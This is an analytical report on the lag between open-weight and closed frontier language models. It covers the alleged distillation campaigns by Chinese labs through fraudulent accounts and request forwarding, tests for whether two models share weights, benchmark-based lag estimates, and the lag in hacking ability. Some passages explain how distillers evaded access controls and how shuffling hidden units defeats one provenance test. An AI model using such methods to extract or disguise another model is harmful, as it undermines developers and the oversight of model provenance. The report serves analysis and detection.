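Evidence on broader ability points to the lower end. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with six times fewer training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts, which is consistent with the GPQA scores.

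### Does only distillation favour developers with less compute?

In his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them. A gap of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. For each way of keeping up, Ho considers whether it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because a technique that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged.

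He doubts that invention adequately explains how open-weight developers obtained their advances. Scarce compute pushes developers towards risky, efficient designs, but testing designs also takes compute, and some of the best advances save more compute at larger scale. Leading developers also pay early-career researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

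Copying doesn't clearly explain open-weight developers' advances either, since the leaders also read papers and hire from rivals. A developer that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders made further progress. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy what works.

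Ho thinks distillation helps poorer developers catch up because it lets them use a model that someone else paid to develop. He guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Distillation can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, and leading developers can withhold their strongest models from customers.

Copying may favour the leaders, since they publish less than open-weight developers do. Leaders can benefit from distillation too. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic improves its own models this way. A company with a stronger unreleased model can distil from it, and its rivals have no access to that model.

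Ho also considers each route largely separately, but their gains can combine. A fourfold gain from distillation and a 2.5-fold gain from more efficient design would multiply to tenfold and cover the whole gap, as long as the leaders didn't adopt the design too. Ho allows that reasoning models could be an exception, and R1 may have matched much of o1's performance with a tenth of the compute.

The larger problem for a policymaker is that Ho's test concerns developers' relative position. If a policymaker is worried about when anyone can download a model that helps with a cyberattack, published methods matter as much as distillation, even if they help the leading developers equally.

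The speed of catch-up alone can't show whether data drives progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that fast catch-up is a sign that it does, and the argument has some merit, because anyone with an account can collect a stronger model's answers as training data. But the RoseTTAFold team caught up in seven months with no outputs from AlphaFold 2 to learn from, and Moonshot had adapted Muon, which is purely a method, within five months of its first record. Training old and new recipes on both old and new data is a much more direct test.

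### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges the companies got around this through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

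The token counts below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Rough tokens | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Request metadata that led to specific researchers; shared payment methods |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
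| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its product plans |

These numbers differ too much for the three cases to be treated as one. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than half of what it used to distil R1 into Qwen2.5, while MiniMax's is more than 30 times as much. Lambert thinks a dataset of about 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. It would also be cheap, since 130 billion tokens cost about $2 million at $15 per million, a price Anthropic has charged for output from its mid-range models.

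DeepSeek's smaller campaign may have been more useful per token. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which yields examples of step-by-step thinking. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so Claude served as the reward model for reinforcement learning. MiniMax's campaign concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

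None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in each attribution and that other companies confirmed some of them. It published its grounds and totals but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. Its claims call for caution because it competes with the companies it accuses and argues in the same statement that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls. However, it is also the company best placed to see the traffic.

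Even complete account records would prove only that a company collected the answers. An investigator would need the training data or a witness to show that the company trained on those answers. Measuring how much they helped would require training the model again without them.

### Later accusations and Kimi K3

Anthropic widened its accusations in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that seven Chinese laboratories were involved and that Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba.

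Anthropic made a new kind of allegation when it accused Moonshot of passing nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's customers to Claude, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. It also believes Moonshot trained on the answers. Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit. China's commerce ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

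*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) points out that forwarding questions to Claude is different from distilling Claude. A distilled model answers by itself, while a forwarding service needs Claude for each forwarded question. If Kimi's online service did forward questions, as alleged, tests of it may partly have measured Claude. Evaluators of open-weight models should therefore run the downloaded weights on hardware they control.

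The US government made its own accusations the same month, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name six companies and say distillation is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They list the teacher models and the skills each company sought, but outsiders can't check the accusations from this list.

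Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek used Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before Claude 3.7, and GPT-5 didn't come out until August. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek did release, but the advisory can't show that the original R1 depended on Claude 3.7 or GPT-5. Moonshot's list of teacher models also includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone may download and use to train other models.

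The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had already made a similar claim in July, citing information held by the government. In September, Anthropic reported that one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, which fits the claim.

The public evidence is weaker. Soon after Kimi K3's release, at least one user received an answer from it stating that it was Claude, made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, then analysed its answers statistically and found that a notable share identified the model as Claude. This suggests that K3 was trained on text generated by Claude, but it doesn't show how Moonshot got that text. Many of Claude's answers are on the web, where a developer can obtain them without opening an account.

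The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's weak results in hacking and maths could also be signs of distillation. Claude's safeguards would leave a model distilled from it few hacking answers to learn from, but the weak hacking result would fit equally well if Moonshot had trained less on hacking. Weak maths is an odd sign of distillation, because the models distilled from R1 kept more of its ability in maths than in other areas, at least on easier problems.

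Moonshot denied the accusations, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster citing CNN. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several outside researchers objected that officials had shown no evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations instead. Claude's answers could explain some of K3's skill at coding, but not its architecture, which Moonshot developed in public over the previous nine months.

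K3 was probably trained on some text from Claude. It is plausible that Moonshot deliberately collected text from Fable 5 on a large scale. Anthropic and the government both say they have evidence of collection by Moonshot, but neither has published enough to prove it. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much worse K3 would be without this text.

The agencies want American companies to make distillation less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists their suggestions, which include limiting the depth of visible reasoning and quietly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model. If companies widely adopt these measures, the effect on how far open-weight models lag will test how much distillation matters. A clear increase in the lag soon afterwards would support the agencies' view, provided that access to chips hadn't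 tightened at the same time.

### Testing whether two models share weights

Weights can show whether a developer started from someone else's model, but they can't settle a dispute about distillation, because a student model can start from its own random weights and learn only from the teacher's answers. This limits what K3's weights can reveal about its origin, although some coverage suggested they might clarify it.

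*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether two models are independent, meaning that each began training from its own random weights. Two models can be independent in this sense even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

The tests rely on the order of a network's hidden units, the small processing units inside each layer. The order is arbitrary because swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. If two models are trained separately, unit 5 in one has no special relationship with unit 5 in the other. Fine-tuning a model, however, preserves the order of its units.

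1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether units tend to pair with the unit in the same position, using a rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair.
4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of so strong a match between independent models, and combine the p-values from all layers.

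If four units pair as 1–1, 2–2, 3–4 and 4–3, the sum of d² is 2 and r is 0.8. An r of 0.8 would mean little with four units, but real layers have thousands.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. It linked Llemma to Llama 2 even though Llemma had trained on 750 billion further tokens after starting from that model. On larger models, it confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

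The false-alarm rate equals the threshold the tester chooses. At 5%, about one in twenty unrelated pairs will look related. The related pairs scored below 10^−300, so a tester can set the threshold at one in a billion and still detect all of them.

Someone hiding the connection can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and a shuffle must move both together or the model breaks. The second test pairs the two models' units once by their gate signals and once by their up signals, then checks whether the pairings agree. They agree when the models are related, even if the units have been shuffled, but not when the models are independent.

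This test also detected every related pair. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be. Zhu and colleagues checked whether the test could miss a pair by retraining a fine-tuned Llama 2's layers of hidden units from scratch, one at a time. The test still detected the connection. They checked for false alarms by training two models on the same data from different random starts. The lowest result was 0.027, which would be a false alarm at a 5% threshold but not at 1%.

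The second test also works on models of different shapes. It identified which layers Meta kept when it cut Llama 3.1-8B down to make Llama 3.2-3B. But it can't tell whether one model derives from the other or both derive from a third, such as Llama 2. Investigators have to use release dates and documentation to establish which came first. Zhu and colleagues also couldn't test every way of disguising a model's origin, so a determined developer might find one that works.

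### Comparing outputs

If one of the models is closed, outsiders can compare only the models' outputs, which is much less reliable. Zhu and colleagues measured how far other models' next-token probabilities differed from Llama 2's. CodeLlama differed more than the original Llama and Amber did, even though CodeLlama derives from Llama 2 and the other two were trained independently. In the eight comparisons they highlight, a cut-off loose enough to catch all four related models would also flag three of the four unrelated ones.

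Another method groups models by the words and phrases they use unusually often. Some readers concluded from the results that DeepSeek had switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to training on those of Google's Gemini. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this, and he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Models may favor the same words because they trained on the same model's outputs or on the same web pages.

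A provider can plant a clearer signal by watermarking its text, which means subtly biasing word choice in a pattern it can later detect. Models trained on such text can learn to produce the watermark themselves. But further fine-tuning weakens the watermark, and a developer that has copied a rival's answers is likely to fine-tune again anyway.

### Declared base models

Most reuse of weights is open and legal, and uploaders often declare it. On Hugging Face, metadata tags can name the base model and state whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge of several models, an adapter (a small add-on) or a quantised copy (the same weights stored with less precision). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models.

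The tags are easy to collect, but a missing tag doesn't show that a developer trained the model from scratch. Only 67% of the models had a model card, the page that documents a model, and many cards were brief or built from templates. Licences are also a poor guide to ancestry. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive down the family tree, sometimes in violation of the original model's terms. Similar metadata doesn't identify a model's parent either, because two fine-tunes of the same model usually resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Upload dates are accurate only from 2 March 2022, because Hugging Face gave every earlier model that date.

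Counts of derivative models can also overstate how much further development a model has led to, because they include quantised copies. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants across several generations, but only five of its 18 direct descendants were fine-tunes. The other 13 were quantised copies, which let more people run the model on cheap hardware but add no new capability. A tracker should count these copies as evidence of how widely a model has spread and count fine-tunes separately as evidence that people are building on it.

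## Measuring how far open-weight models trail the frontier

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier on one combined measure of general ability. Other estimates from 2026 range from about one to ten months. Much of the variation comes from which tests researchers chose and how they decided that one model had caught up with another, so a lag estimate is of little use to policymakers unless they know how it was measured.

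### Calculating the backward lag

The backward lag is the time since frontier models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. It is measured from existing models, whereas the time open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier can only be forecast. The calculation has six steps.

1. Choose a measure of capability and keep to one version of it. Most trackers use an index that combines several benchmarks.
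2. List the closed models with their public release dates and scores, and keep those that set a record.
3. List the open-weight models with the dates on which people could download the weights.
4. For each open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored at least as high.
5. Count the days from that closed model's release to the release of the weights. This is the lag at release.
6. For the lag on a later day, count up to that day instead, using whichever open-weight model is then the best.

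Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as of 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

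The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops. Suppose open-weight developers set a new record every three months, and each record-setting model is two months behind the frontier at release. The lag then climbs from two months to five between releases. For the same models, the reported lag would be two months if measured at release but 3.5 months if averaged over all days.

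Mistaking a model's announcement date for the release date of its weights also shortens the lag. Raschka gives Kimi K3 a lag of 95 days at release, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April to the planned release of K3's weights on 27 July. Counting to Moonshot's announcement on 16 July would have given 84 days.

### Brackets and fitted trends

Closed models come out weeks or months apart, so an open-weight model rarely has exactly the same score as one of them. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes a way to handle this by giving the lag as a range. Counting back to the closed model that scores just above the open-weight model gives the shorter lag, and counting back to the one that scores just below it gives the longer lag. Raschka's figures are at the shorter end of this range.

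The alternative is to fit one line to the scores of leading closed models over time and another to those of leading open-weight models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines.

A bracket needs few assumptions, but it depends heavily on release schedules. If a closed developer delays a launch by a month, the lag can shrink by a month without any change in what either side can build. Fitted lines smooth out these timing effects and show whether the lag is growing, but the result depends on the type of curve chosen, and one unusually good model barely moves a line fitted to two years of earlier ones.

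scaling01 prefers fitted lines for judging the race between the US and China. For tracking risk, the bracket is probably the better main figure, because people can misuse the best model available to download even if it is far above the trend. The fitted lines can then help show whether that model is an outlier.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. It borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In that theory, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Ho and colleagues treat models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions:

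score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every predicted score between 0% and 100%.

On the scale in the original paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%. With a slope of 6, they would score 8% and 98%. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range, so it saturates sooner.

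The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a computer searches for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method still works because two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third model that shares benchmarks with each of them.

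Epoch AI first rescales multiple-choice test scores so that random guessing earns zero. It gives a score only to models with at least four benchmark results.

The scale needs fixed points because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

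New results change the scores of old models in Epoch AI's index. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.6 in the October 2025 edition and 142.2 in the May 2026 edition, though nobody had altered the model. OpenAI's o3 rose by about 3 points over the same period, so the gap between them hardly changed. A tracker should therefore compare models using scores from the same edition.

The index also uses one number to describe each model. This works fairly well, as the formula explained on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, an image benchmark where Gemini models did better than predicted. A model can therefore trail the frontier by months overall but match it in one field, so hacking and biology need separate measurements.

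### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI has used the ECI to estimate the lag twice. In October 2025 it found an average of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding), and in May 2026 an average of four months since the start of that year.

On 1 May 2026, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it.

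CAISI uses a simpler version of item response theory that gives each task a difficulty but no slope. A 400-point advantage on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

A separate comparison in spring 2026 used 17 individual benchmarks rather than a combined index. Researchers set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model passed each one. Across about 110 such measurements, open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

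| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Method | Backward lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Leading models since January 2023 | ECI, average over capability levels, statistical ties count as caught up | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Leading models, January to May 2026 | ECI, average over days, statistical ties count as caught up | 4 months |
| CAISI | 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks, some of them private | About 8 months |
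| CAISI | 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks, one of them private | About 6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Spring 2026 | First model of each kind past each threshold | Each benchmark separately | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 months (private) |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index, first closed model to match the score | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | Same | 177 days |

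The estimates disagree partly because the methods treat near misses differently. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. If the open-weight model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI counted the open-weight model as having caught up. Without this allowance, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

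Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how the allowance works. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 points. The first closed model with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. By a strict count, the lag at release was 153 days, or five months. But K2.6's score has an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, so it may have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro or some later models, and giving it the benefit of the doubt shortens the lag.

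The allowance makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier when scores are noisier, so six months is the better figure to compare with Raschka's or CAISI's. It is also consistent with the average gap of 8 points that Epoch AI found, since the frontier rises 14 points a year and takes about seven months to rise 8.

Epoch AI's two estimates of the lag, three months and then four, are weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Four months is well inside the error range of the first estimate, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two. The first estimate also covers the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model.

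Some estimates compare countries instead. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This is consistent with the 3.5-month lag for open-weight models over nearly the same period, because the open-weight group also includes the American Llama models. CAISI also compares the two countries, but the models it tested here were Chinese and open-weight, so its results fit either comparison.

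### Public and private tests

Developers can tune a model to any popular kind of test, and if a benchmark is public, its questions may also end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose. Both the tuning and the leaked questions raise the model's score more than its ability at other work.

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of test can matter.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
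|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

In DeepSeek's own report, which used different benchmarks from CAISI's, the model appeared about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

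Training to the test doesn't explain all of this difference. Every model in the table scores above 90% on the school mathematics test, so that test couldn't show a large gap even if one existed. SWE-bench Verified and PortBench make a fairer comparison, since both involve software. DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is private. But it also trailed by 39 points on a public set of hacking challenges, so newer and harder tests can produce large gaps even when they are public.

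Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, assumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones because they want to appear close behind. He calls it naive to explain their results by this alone, since their models also do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests. He points to the market for training environments (simulated tasks for reinforcement learning), where leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments and followers buy them later at a steep discount. Followers can therefore keep up on any benchmark for which someone can build a similar environment.

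Keeping the questions private prevents a developer from training on them but not from training on similar tasks. The researchers who compared the 17 benchmarks therefore suspect that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests, though they had no direct measurements of real work.

Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run a Chinese developer's model on another company's service instead of the developer's own, and faults in that service sometimes lower the model's scores. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private questions. For example, OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which may have raised its models' scores.

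### Can CAISI's estimate be trusted?

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they can't tell whether it is fair or contains mistakes. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda. It adds that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the US and China, while the index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, shows a fairly steady one.

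CAISI has reasonable answers to the charge that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check for errors. DeepSeek's model also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent foundation. The longer lag on private tests in the 17-benchmark comparison also supports CAISI's result. Outsiders still cannot check PortBench itself, so the eight-month figure would be stronger if CAISI gave the test to a second laboratory.

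CAISI's July evaluation found a lag two months shorter for GLM-5.2 than for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which makes it harder to accuse CAISI of always finding a large and growing gap. But the result is weak evidence that the lag really shrank. On the eight benchmarks that CAISI reports for both models, GLM-5.2 was barely better than DeepSeek V4 Pro except at hacking, and it scored slightly lower on PortBench (42% against 44%). Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model four months newer than the one it matched with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One likely reason is that the July benchmarks no longer included ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed badly.

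Small choices in the test set-up also affect the results. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and the scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, so a tester who didn't know about the prompt would have underestimated the model.

The private results are probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. Together with Epoch AI's strict count, they suggest that open-weight models lagged by roughly six to eight months in the first half of 2026. A four-month lag fairly describes how the models compared on public tests when close calls are decided in favor of open-weight models.

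### Kimi K3 on two indices

Before Moonshot announced K3, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was 6–12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After the announcement, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Lambert gave a more cautious estimate in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

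scaling01 calculated the lag on two indices.

| Measure | Closed models on either side of K3 | Bracket | Fitted trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Fable 5 came out 37 days before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, and Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before. On the preliminary ECI, the two closed models that bracket K3 were 133 and 161 days old at the announcement. K3 scored much closer to the older one, so the best single estimate of the lag is 5.3 months. If the lag were measured to 27 July, the planned release date for the weights, the range would be 1.6 to 2.0 months based on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and 4.7 to 5.7 months based on the ECI.

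The two indices differ mainly in what they reward. Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand, and at the time 58% of the weight went to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is very good at. The index also doesn't account for how difficult each benchmark is. scaling01 considers it more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general capability. The ECI estimates difficulty from the data and covers a wider range of skills, including some that K3 is weak in. On FrontierMath, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed model seven months older.

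Moonshot's own results lean the same way as the Intelligence Index. Of the 35 benchmarks it reported, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested long documents or text-only advanced mathematics. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 might outscore Fable 5 on their own set of agent benchmarks, which would mean no lag. They still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because it comes with better software.

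Combining the tests differently can change the estimated lag, even within one company's data. The Progress Index that Raschka used also comes from Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the index applies item response theory to the company's evaluations instead of using weights set by hand. It puts K3 behind by 95 days, or 3.1 months.

The ECI result also has a wide margin of error. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Among the closed models in Epoch AI's May table, the low end would match GPT-5.2 Pro, released 7.1 months before the announcement, and the high end would match GPT-5.5, released 2.8 months before. These lags are approximate because the scores come from different editions of the index. Even the shorter lag is longer than the whole Intelligence Index bracket.

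K3 could still mark a change that the fitted lines are slow to reflect. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* points out that the model's preliminary ECI score falls exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so the ECI gives little sign of such a change. On the Progress Index, the lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro. This is some evidence that the gap is narrowing, but two releases from one company are too few to establish a trend.

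"A matter of weeks" therefore fairly describes K3's lag in coding and agent work at release. For general capability, about five months is a better estimate, with a plausible range of three to seven.

### Models that closed developers hold back

Some closed developers keep models stronger than the public frontier to themselves or share them with a few partners. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected outsiders got access on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, a model of similar ability, on 9 June.

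Holding back a model does not immediately change the backward lag. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at about 161 and found that including it increased the leaders' current advantage but did not change K3's bracket, because K3 scored far below that level.

The effect appears once an open-weight model reaches the level of the hidden one. Ergo matched Fable 5 on the Progress Index 175 days after Fable 5's public release. If Anthropic already had that level of ability on 24 February, Ergo was 280 days behind, or about nine months. The true lag is uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the February version was as good as the later ones. Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could add about a month to the lag.

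Counting from the closed model's public release measures how long the public had a capability only through closed services. An estimate of how far behind open-weight developers are technically should instead start from the earliest date on which the closed model existed, and should be a range where that date is uncertain.

### Does the lag move in cycles?

Cloutier and colleagues argue for measuring the lag by era rather than as one continuous trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that started each era. In the first, Llama 3.1-405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024. In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude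 that the catch-up time halves with each era.

The cycles themselves are plausible. Lambert also observes that the skills people care about, and so the benchmarks they use, change every 12 to 18 months.

The halving is much less certain, because it rests on only three eras and on benchmarks chosen partly by taste. It also depends on which model starts the current era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and no open-weight model passed it until GLM-5.2, six months later. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

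If the cycles are real, a short lag may mean only that a cycle is ending. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1-405B closed the gap completely in July 2024. Seven weeks later OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and open-weight developers were behind again.

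## Measuring the lag in dangerous capabilities

The best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the closed frontier in hacking by roughly four to seven months. Nobody has measured the lag in biology nearly as well. A government needs a separate figure for each dangerous skill, because a model's lag in that skill can be much shorter or longer than its overall lag.

### Why general scores aren't enough

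CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a six-month lag in overall ability. But it found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

Kimi K3 had the opposite profile. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of the benchmarks Moonshot reported, but when government testers asked it to build exploits (programs that use a software flaw to attack a system), it scored 32% on a benchmark where Opus 4.8 had scored 38%.

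A dangerous skill can also improve without a new base model, so anyone watching only for large new pretraining runs can miss the improvement. Z.ai planned to release the weights of GLM-5.3 about ten weeks after those of GLM-5.2. According to the model page, *GLM-5.3*, the two share a base model and every gain came from post-training. Scores on exploit benchmarks more than doubled, and Z.ai writes that hacking ability grew faster than it expected.

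### How testers measure hacking ability

The simplest tests are short tasks that each need one or two skills. AISI has 96 of them and used 70 in its July 2026 study, so that it could compare new models with old ones. It sorts them by the experience a person would need:

- 18 suit someone technical who knows little about security.
- 25 suit someone with one to three years in security.
- 19 suit someone with three to ten years.
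- 8 suit someone with more than ten.

Each model got five attempts at each task, and AISI compared average success rates.

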